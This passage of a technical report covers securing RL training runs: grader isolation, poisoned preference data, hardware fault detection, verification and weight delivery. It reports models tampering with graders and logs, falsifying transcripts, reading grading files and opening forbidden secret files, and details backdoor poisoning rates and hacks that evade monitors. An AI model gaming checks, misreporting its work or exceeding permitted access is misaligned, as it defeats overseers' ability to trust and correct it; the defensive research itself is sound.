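Some of the models also targeted the grader. They tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, put malicious code into the evaluator's container, and print text designed to mislead the grader. OpenAI saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

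OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks during training, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult, at this scale, to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A single false pass has the most influence on tasks that can't be solved as intended. Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

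### How learned cheating generalizes

A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's production coding environments. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, these models became misaligned more generally, including in behaviour unrelated to the coding tasks. If this holds for other runs, fixing a faulty grader partway through training may not undo what the policy has already learned from it.

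One explanation is that the policy learns to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. This is hard to test because a model that pursues approval behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

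The team applied this to two checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The earlier checkpoint's figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

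The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. But a separate experiment supports the link with cheating. After researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 points.

Such a policy can use information about the grader even if it can't change the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late o3 checkpoints searched for and read grading files, in up to a third of samples on some tests. Graders therefore need protection against reading as well as writing.

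### Poisoned preference data

Qualities such as harmlessness have no simple test, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, and use it to score the policy's rollouts. An annotator can therefore influence the policy through their choices, even without access to the cluster.

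*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the standard early study of this risk. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who wanted a model to give harmful answers whenever a secret input appeared. They poisoned part of a public preference dataset and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the safe answer above the unsafe one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

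| Share of examples poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the secret input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 percent | 73.3 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 74.5 percent | 42.5 percent |
| 3 percent | 74.1 percent | 38.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 74.4 percent | 28.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 74.1 percent | 27.2 percent |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the training examples, or 212 conversations, was enough to make the reward model prefer harmful answers when a secret input appeared. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

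Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. In models of both sizes, the backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5 percent of the data was poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the annotator can no longer write or label answers, because the policy generates them and the reward model scores them. A second training pass over the data lowered the threshold to 3 percent, though the backdoor was weaker. An attack on a single harmful topic also worked at 3 percent.

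Rando and Tramèr thought 5 percent might be impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages, which would help the attacker. They suggested having one person write each prompt and another rank the answers, so that no single annotator controls the whole example.

Later work reports lower thresholds for other methods. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It cites another in which flipping 0.3 percent of labels was enough to manipulate a model. DPO removes the stage that protected the policy in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

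*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoning was log-linear in the share of poisoned data. This means that going from 0.1 to 1 percent increases the effect about as much as going from 1 to 10 percent. Removing most of the bad labels might therefore leave much of the effect in place.

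A model can learn an attacker's preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers used DPO to train two models on data in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their own answers to new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also notes that changes to preference labels affect the policy less directly, and less predictably, than changes to numerical rewards.

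How realistic these attacks are depends on who can change the labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, explicitly assumes that an adversary has access to the annotators. An attack through a compromised training platform would not require this access. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how such a platform could select examples on a chosen topic and reverse their labels before the reward model is trained on them. For a developer with trusted annotators, write access to the stored labels may be the larger risk.

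Runs that use answer checkers don't need preference labels, but they are still vulnerable to poisoned data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor with 200 poisoned prompts, about 2 percent of the training set, without changing the grader. In the mathematics run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the backdoor's secret input produced harmful answers 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for a model trained on clean data. The two models had almost the same accuracy on general tests. The result shows that an intact grader is not sufficient protection, but the experiment used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for much larger ones.

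### Keeping the grader out of reach

Most current defences start by grading outside the sandbox where the policy worked. In Reflection's run, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a separate environment tested the policy's patch, so other changes the policy had made to its own environment could not directly affect the test. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this separation with software that runs a known solution, records which files the solution changes, and sends only the specified outputs to an isolated grader.

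The grader's tests and reference answers should be read-only copies that the policy cannot reach. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares the grading program's hash with that of its official release. It reads the grade from the grader's own output instead of a file that the agent could modify, and stops any processes that the agent left running.

Hidden tests keep the policy from writing code that passes only the tests it has seen. *sudo L7* copies the grading rubric into the container only after the agent has finished. Reflection removed later commits, which could contain the solution, from the policy's copies of software projects. During reinforcement learning, though, every score reveals a little about the hidden tests, and the policy may attempt the same task many times. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) avoids this in its final assessment by running the test set once and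 returning no feedback. A developer could similarly reserve some tests that never contribute to the reward.

**Signed scores.** If a grader signs only the score, an intruder could attach a signed 1 to another rollout, so the signature also has to cover the rollout's hash, the task and the grader's version. Ghosh's system also signs the evidence behind the score. A signer outside the agent's reach records each command before it takes effect. Afterwards, a grader with no network connection calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services. Anyone who has the record can repeat the calculation and detect an altered score. If the record has a gap, the score is zero.

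This needs three extra containers for each rollout. Reflection had 110,000 rollouts in progress at once, which would need 330,000 more containers, so a large run might sign full records for only some tasks.

A second service can regrade a random sample of rollouts and compare the results with the scores in the buffer. If it checks 1 percent of rollouts, an intruder who alters 100 scores escapes detection about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who alters 500 escapes less than 1 percent of the time. The service needs its own credentials and a copy of each rollout that the first grader can't change. Spare capacity may already exist, since the judge GPUs in Alibaba's test were idle more than 90 percent of the time. A judge model can give the same answer different scores, so the operator first has to measure how often scores differ without tampering.

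**Audits of high scores.** Passes should get closer examination than failures because false passes do the most damage. In Reflection's run, a judge model read every submission that passed its tests, along with the tests, and successful hacks received a reward of zero. Other judges investigated suspicious passes and checked whether groups with no successes had failed because of a broken environment. Reflection also looked for identical or very similar patches that had received different grades. These differences can reveal an altered score or an unreliable grader even when no one knows the right answer.

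Penalizing the reward hacks that an audit finds can teach the policy to hack in ways that the audit misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this in six simple environments whose monitors could detect only some kinds of hack. Penalizing or discarding the detected cases nearly eliminated detectable hacking but left high rates of undetectable hacking. The model had only 135 million parameters, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a frontier run. This risk is a reason to keep some audits separate from the reward.

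Developers can also test a grader before the run. Ghosh requires honest solutions to score 1 and scripted cheats to score 0, and publishes 40 such cheats for two tasks. Ghosh added some of them after trial runs and a hostile review exposed faults in earlier versions, such as a grader that accepted faked test results. In 127 episodes with Claude Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, the model took no shortcut that the graders rewarded. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against the graders, as in reinforcement learning, might still find one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead deliberately adds known loopholes, so that software can reliably count how often an agent uses them.

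### What a separate machine leaves open

Moving the grader to another machine prevents the policy from editing the tests or stopping the grading process, provided the sandbox has no other way to reach that machine. But the grader still has to read what the policy wrote, and the policy can influence it through that text.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes such a failure in reinforcement learning experiments that used a judge model. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass attempts that should have failed. A firewall between the agent and the judge would have made no difference, because the text arrived through the normal channel. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's actions stopped the problem in follow-up experiments. *sudo L7* takes the sensible precaution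 of putting tags around material from the agent so that the grader does not mistake it for part of its own instructions, but the grader still reads that material.

A grader that uses unit tests has to run the policy's code, so moving the grader moves that code too. In an early version of one of Ghosh's graders, the policy's code could search for the hidden test cases. The repaired version runs the code under an account with few permissions, in a restricted area that contains only the code and the program needed to run it. Each test runs in its own process and can return only an answer, so printed text cannot be mistaken for a result.

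Running the grader on a separate machine also doesn't help if the grader itself is wrong or poisoned. In one of Ghosh's tasks, agents had to replace a leaked password without opening a file of other services' secrets. They opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually during a broad search for leftover copies of the password. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this on any machine. After Ghosh restated the rule in the instructions and explained that such searches broke it, no agent opened the file in another 24 episodes. Ghosh's company sells licenses to similar tasks, but the code and results for this one are public.

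*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* treats separation as a first step. The system then repeatedly searches for ways to cheat and closes them while preserving legitimate solutions.

A grader that only compares a number with a known answer is exposed to very little of the policy's text, but it misses cheating such as the agent's copying of the library. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward agents for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They should catch more cheating, but they have to read a record of the agent's actions, so that record needs protection too.

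OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records changed the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The two statements may refer to different records. Ghosh's graders use records signed outside the agent's reach instead of transcripts. These include the operating system's reports of which protected files the agent opened.

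## Checking the learner's own computation

The learner can compute the wrong update even when the rollouts are genuine and the scores are accurate. A defective chip may get a multiplication wrong, or an intruder may have changed the training code. The learner's errors spread further than those of a single worker or grader, because every rollout worker loads the weights the learner publishes.

Accidents and tampering look alike at first. Nobody knows the correct weights in advance, so the operator sees only signs that something is wrong, such as a jump in the loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) or a mismatch between two copies of the model that should be identical. Engineers designed most published checks to find faulty hardware, and only some would also work against an adversary.

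### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes several causes. Radiation can flip a bit, though this is comparatively rare at ground level. A chip may also have a manufacturing defect or degrade with age, and it may fail only when it is hot or heavily loaded. Error-correcting codes in memory typically repair one wrong bit and detect two, but they don't check arithmetic. If a chip adds two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong sum without raising an error.

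The damage depends on which bit changes. Training often uses a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the digits. If the value is 0.001, flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than 1 percent, flipping one of the middle exponent bits turns it into 0.256, and flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵. When Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately corrupted matrix multiplications in a small model, only changes to exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss.

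*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pretraining run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

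More recent reports describe the same problem. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traced occasional sudden jumps in the loss to a single faulty GPU. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, presented in July 2026, describes AEGIS, a detector that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production use. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with about one per 3.5 million in Meta's run. The higher rate may reflect better detection rather than worse chips. At the AEGIS rate, a four-week run of Reflection's size would have three or four incidents, with about three on rollout workers and an average of 0.7 on the learner.

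### What faulty machines do to a model

Ma and colleagues studied silent data corruption on 15 real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed stress tests, whereas many studies use artificial errors. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with software that made all healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the fault.

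One faulty machine got nearly 3 percent of the values wrong in the forward computation of its attention layers, while three others made no errors in the same test. The errors added little noise to the gradient, at most 5.1 percent of its size in any single step. During pretraining, the weights on faulty machines still drifted away from those on the healthy machine, although the loss remained almost identical. On most faulty machines, the weights drifted at similar rates regardless of how often the machine made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error pushes training onto a different path, and that the weights then diverge mainly because of the shape of the loss surface.

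A faulty machine can send training down a different path without making the model worse. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on question-answering tasks. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91 percent on the healthy machine.

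These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects more visible than in a large run where nearly all machines are healthy. They also covered only pretraining and fine-tuning. A follow-up on real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the harm depends on how stable the training is. Neither study tested reinforcement learning, where the harm could be greater because training can be unstable.

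The loss can also be a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors at different points in two models with about 130 million parameters. During the forward pass, errors in most places disturbed the loss sharply, but the effect then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. The researchers therefore compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results, and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. The checks slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on models with up to about a billion parameters.

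### How operators look for faults

ByteRobust, a system that keeps ByteDance's large training jobs running, combines several kinds of check. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time training productively.

ByteRobust monitors the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). It treats a fivefold rise in either as a warning, along with any NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. If a NaN appears in the loss, ByteRobust suspends training and runs standard hardware and network tests. If these find nothing, each machine loads a reference model with preset weights and performs one training step on a fixed input. ByteRobust removes any machine whose output is wrong by even one bit. If every machine passes, ByteRobust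 restarts the job, then tries an earlier version of the code, then replays part of the job on smaller groups of machines.

The replay finds the faulty machine by elimination. Suppose the job uses 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutively numbered machines and runs a reduced version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, ByteRobust regroups all the machines by their remainder after division by six and repeats the test. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both failing groups. This assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of these incidents.

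Only 1.23 percent of failures in 19 large jobs needed the replay. But problems that produce a NaN take 71 minutes to resolve on average, compared with about a minute and a half for an ordinary GPU software error. In one case of silent data corruption, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines.

Hardware self-tests miss many defects. Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70 percent of silent data corruption cases in ByteDance's production environment. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of defects in a study of 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster. Whether a defect shows up depends on the data the chip is processing, so a GPU can pass a standard test and still fail on the real job. A replay reproduces more of the job's actual conditions than a standard test does.

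**Comparing replicas.** Large learners often hold several copies of the model, called replicas. The replicas process different parts of each batch, average their gradients, and apply the same update, so their weights should stay identical to the last bit. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically hashing each replica's weights and comparing the hashes. This caught defective GPUs, as well as bugs in the training software that would otherwise have caused slow drift.

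The comparison misses errors that enter before the averaging. If one GPU computes a wrong gradient, the error becomes part of the average, every replica applies it, and all the hashes still match. Catching the error requires computing the gradient again. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare replica to repeat the work of one regular replica at each step. In a learner with 64 replicas, the spare would add about 1.6 percent more compute and could check each regular replica once every 64 steps. AEGIS adds only 0.86 percent because it looks for signs of corruption first and runs a definitive check only when it finds them.

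Altenbernd and colleagues show that recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update can limit the damage from intermittent errors. Recomputing on the same chip is less reliable if the fault is permanent, because the second calculation may repeat the error. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in 7,664 training runs.

### Telling a fault from an intruder

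The cause of an alarm is rarely clear from the alarm itself. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 62 failures involved illegal memory access, 21 caused by infrastructure and 41 by users' code. Of four NaN incidents, three came from infrastructure and one from code. The classification had no category for sabotage. If sabotaged code had crashed a run, reverting to an earlier version would have fixed the run, and engineers would probably have investigated the change as an ordinary bug.

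Operators can start by running a fixed test on the suspect GPU and on others with the same software. If only the suspect GPU keeps failing, a hardware fault is the likely cause. If the original machine passes its tests but a replay on another machine disagrees with the recorded result, tampering becomes more plausible but not certain, because intermittent faults can disappear during an investigation. One of the machines in Ma and colleagues' study showed errors at every step under light monitoring but very few once closer monitoring slowed it down.

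ByteRobust isolates suspect machines quickly, which makes sense when thousands of GPUs are idle, but a fast restart can destroy evidence that investigators need if an intruder caused the problem. The operator should therefore save the weights, batch, code version and logs from a suspicious step before restarting.

The hardware checks also assume that machines report their actual results and behave the same way in a test as in training. A compromised machine might do neither, so detecting one requires either a trusted observer or an independent calculation.

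### Verification between pipeline stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted observers in pipeline-parallel training, where the model's layers are split into stages held by different workers. Workers pass activations (intermediate values) forward through the stages and gradients back. A dishonest worker can corrupt either, and the error may become noticeable only several stages later.

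SENTINEL places verifiers between the stages. These are inexpensive machines, without GPUs, that all the traffic passes through. Each verifier keeps a moving average of what workers at that stage normally send:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current mean

With β = 0.9, an old average of 2.0 and a current mean of 3.0 give a new average of 2.1. The average therefore follows gradual changes in training but moves little after a sudden one.

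The verifier uses four distance metrics to measure how far each worker's values are from this average. It sets the limits from the spread of recent honest deviations. Suppose the middle half of them lies between 0.10 and 0.14, with a median of 0.12. The spread is 0.04, and the usual rule allows 1.5 times the spread on either side of the median, so the verifier flags deviations above 0.18 or below 0.06. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme, and clean behaviour gradually clears a worker's record.

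Dolatabadi and colleagues summarize their results as F1 scores above 85 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of accused workers that are dishonest, with recall, the share of dishonest workers that the method catches. The largest test, with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, had an F1 of only 79.6 percent, because recall was 68.6 percent despite precision of 94.9 percent. The final loss was still close to that of a run without attacks, at 3.71 compared with 3.67. In a separate test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 geographically distributed workers, training failed without verification and continued normally with it.

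Some gradient manipulations escaped detection completely in the main tests, but they raised the final loss only from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. This fits the paper's mathematical result that undetected workers can move training away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. The result holds only if dishonest workers are a minority at every stage. The method also needs trusted verifiers and an initial period with only honest workers.

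The guarantee covers whether training converges, and a model with a backdoor can still converge. Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from their method's scope. SENTINEL is therefore good evidence that low-overhead monitoring can stop workers from ruining a training run, but it gives little assurance against an adversary who wants the run to succeed with one hidden change. Its tests also used ordinary text prediction, whereas in reinforcement learning the tasks and rewards change as the policy improves, which could make normal traffic harder to predict.

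### Settling a dispute with one operation

An independent calculation can give a stronger guarantee. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), at least two parties, called trainers, run the same training program. The client accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power can work out who is wrong.

The referee first finds the training step where the two runs diverged. Suppose there were 8,000 steps and each trainer saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The trainers send the hashes of these checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. They rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and then rerun those to find the exact step. The two reruns together take less than 6 percent of the original work.

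A single step of a large model is still too much for the referee to recompute, so the second phase divides the step into operations, such as individual matrix multiplications. Each trainer sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the trainers disagree and, if they used the same inputs, recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

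The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all are dishonest, it may accept a wrong result, and no dispute arises if they all submit the same one. Two machines running the same compromised software could easily do that, so the trainers need independent administrators and software as well as separate hardware.

Verde also requires honest trainers to produce results that match to the last bit, so the team wrote a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. With the library, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer on one type of GPU, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126 percent longer on a similar GPU with more memory. The library supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer. Running everything twice at least doubles the computation on top of that overhead. The total is still far less than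 for a cryptographic proof, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

Exact agreement now requires less overhead than it did then, as UniMatch showed for matching workers with learners, but duplicating a frontier run remains expensive. A laboratory could still use the search procedure in its own investigations. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) already uses bitwise comparison to debug production training.

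### Attestation and confidential computing

A laboratory that rents GPUs may not be able to check much of the learner's computation by repeating it. Confidential computing instead tries to protect the original computation by running the program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the machine owner's other software cannot read or change.

For attestation, the processor hashes the software as it loads. The hardware signs these hashes, called measurements, and the customer compares them with the expected values before sending any data or keys. The GPU provides a similar report on its own firmware and security settings. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), GPU attestation also depends on a trusted environment on the machine's CPU.

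The encryption on Nvidia's H100 protects data and commands travelling between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the newer B100 protects both. The links matter for a learner because its GPUs exchange gradients at every step.

Most published measurements of confidential computing overhead are for inference. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports less than 7 percent overhead for most language model queries, mainly from transfers between CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. Both papers were written for companies in the field, but the Blackwell paper, written for Confidential.ai,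 compares performance with and without confidential computing on the same physical machine.

A learner's overhead could be quite different. Asad and Grunseid found a fixed overhead for each operation the CPU starts, which matters less with large batches, and another that grows with encrypted traffic between GPUs. Learners use large batches but also exchange a lot of data, and a test on one machine cannot measure the overhead of a run across hundreds. Rollout workers have another problem because they frequently load new weights. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites tests in which machines without confidential computing swapped models faster.

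In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks on the trusted environments of Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with access to the hardware could defeat its memory protection and, in some cases, recover keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, the attacker could forge a report that software was running in a protected environment when it was not. Because GPU attestation depends on the CPU's trusted environment, this would undermine the GPU's report too. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack.

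The attacks matter less in a laboratory's own guarded data centre than on rented hardware, where the supplier has physical access. Attestation still protects the customer from remote intruders and from the supplier's ordinary administrators, but a customer who doesn't trust the supplier can't rely on it alone. Attestation also doesn't detect silent data corruption. A GPU with correct firmware but a worn-out arithmetic unit would pass, because attestation measures the software and not the results it produces.

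### Reproducible but poisoned

If a laboratory replays part of a run on separate machines and gets exactly the same weights, it has established that the recorded program, applied to the recorded inputs, produces the recorded result. This rules out problems such as a one-off hardware error, a machine that departed from the program, or a direct edit to the weights during the replayed steps. It does not rule out tampering with the program or inputs before they were recorded.

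If an intruder has changed a wrong answer's score in the rollout buffer from 0 to 1, a replay from the same buffer uses the false score and produces the same update, so it doesn't reveal the tampering. It would also fail to reveal a poisoned rollout, a backdoor in the starting checkpoint or a malicious library installed on both sets of machines.

Arun and colleagues' guarantee depends on starting weights, data and a program that the client supplies. It supports the conclusion that a run is untampered only if someone has independently established that all three are trustworthy. In pretraining, a developer can inspect and hash the dataset before the run begins, but reinforcement learning creates much of its data during the run, so the full dataset can't be approved in advance. The replay has to start from rollouts and scores whose origin the operator has checked separately, and from software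 that someone outside the original team has rebuilt from reviewed code.

An asynchronous run needs more detailed records, because two runs with the same tasks and seeds can use different batches. To repeat a step exactly, the operator needs the batch in its original order, the recorded probabilities and expert choices, the settings, and the learner's complete state at the start. In the proportions Meta reported, the weights and optimizer state together are three times the size of the model, or about 3 terabytes for Beam. Saving this at every step would be expensive, so a laboratory would probably replay only selected stretches of the run.

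For a learner with 1,920 GPUs, replaying 1 percent of the steps would keep about 19 GPUs busy. This would quickly expose a machine that often computed steps incorrectly. But an intruder who altered a single step would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding detection, and every later step would replay correctly from the altered weights. The operator can also hash the full state after each step and check that the next step starts from a state with the same hash. That would catch a change made between steps, but only replaying the altered step would show that its calculation was wrong.

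## Getting the right weights to the rollout workers

After each update, the learner must send the new policy to every rollout worker, whether in the same building or on another continent. Each delivery route leaves copies of the weights in different places, and anyone who can write to one of those places can change the model the workers run.

### Routes for complete copies

The fastest route moves weights from the learner's GPUs directly into the workers' GPU memory. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds. Other work often takes longer than the network transfer. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the learner sends about 260 gigabytes after every step. The network could deliver that to a receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but the update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the system also has to gather,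 convert and load the weights.

Direct transfer needs no storage server, so an intruder has to reach the sending machine, the receiving machine or the network between them. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* also keeps the weights out of the machines' ordinary memory during transfer. *Miles v0.1* offers a direct mode that instead builds a complete model in the sending machine's ordinary memory and uses the same buffer for every worker that machine serves, so an alteration there would reach all of them.

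Workers can also pass weights to one another. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which the learner and the workers were in different data centres. One worker waited 2.5 seconds for a 9-billion-parameter model to arrive over the slow link, and the others then fetched it over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. This saves time, but every other copy in the second data centre depends on the first copy to arrive there.

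Relay servers suit workers that are far apart. For INTELLECT-2, which used volunteers' machines, Prime Intellect built a relay network called SHARDCAST. It splits the weights into pieces so that workers can start downloading before the relay has the whole file. Jaghouar and colleagues report that sending 62 gigabytes to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. Someone who took over a relay could alter the newest weights, or hand out older ones, since each relay keeps the last five versions. The team decided against transfers between workers because they would have exposed the volunteers' machines to one another.

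With shared object storage, the learner uploads each version of the weights to a storage service and the workers download it when they are ready, so the two sides can start, stop and fail independently. But the storage provider, or anyone with write credentials, could change the files.

### Sending only the changes

Sending complete copies of the weights is wasteful because few of the values workers use change in any one update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* attributes this to rounding. The learner stores weights as 32-bit numbers, but the workers use less precise 16-bit numbers, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.000039, while a typical update in the paper's runs is about 0.000003. The small changes accumulate in the learner's copy until one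 of them alters the rounded value. In the paper's tests, about 99 percent of the rounded values stayed the same from one step to the next.

The paper's system, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an average update was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. Over a 400-megabit-per-second connection, a worker could download, apply and check an update in 3.9 seconds, while starting from a full copy took 281 seconds.

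AREAL-DTE uses the same idea for larger models. Peng and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model took about 12 seconds to synchronize within a cluster, compared with 83 to 89 seconds for a full copy. They calculate that synchronizing between clusters over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take 71 to 80 seconds instead of 18 minutes. *ROSE* (2026), which borrows GPUs from clusters that serve models to users, also sends sparse changes. This cut transfers between clusters to tens of seconds, 9 to 12 times faster than before.

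Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to reduce the amount of data sent. It freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional matrices, called an adapter. *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) describes a system called HiLo that reduces the data further. The learner sends a compressed gradient, and each worker repeats the learner's update to calculate the new adapter itself. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this cut the data from 139.5 megabytes to as little as about 2.2 megabytes (1.6 percent).

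| System | What it sends | Time | Where someone could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fabric-lib* | A trillion-parameter model | 1.2 seconds | Memory of the sending or receiving machines |
| SHARDCAST | 62 GB, full model | 14 minutes | Relay servers |
| AREAL-DTE | 2.5 to 2.9 GB of changes | 71 to 80 seconds at 1 Gb/s | Shared storage, or the worker's earlier copy |
| PULSESync | 108 MB of changes | 3.9 seconds at 400 Mb/s | Object storage, relays, or the worker's earlier copy |
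| HiLo | About 2.2 MB of gradient data | About 0.3 seconds at 62.5 Mb/s, transfer only | The message, or the worker's earlier adapter and optimizer state |

### Four failures

Suppose the learner publishes version 213 of the policy. Delivery can fail in four ways:

- **Corrupted weights.** The worker receives version 213 with accidental errors, for example from a faulty disk.
- **Substituted weights.** Someone replaces version 213 with a different model under the same name.
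- **Old weights presented as new.** The worker receives a genuine copy of version 190 with the label 213. Security engineers call this a rollback.
- **Copied weights.** The worker receives the right model, and someone who controls the worker takes a copy.

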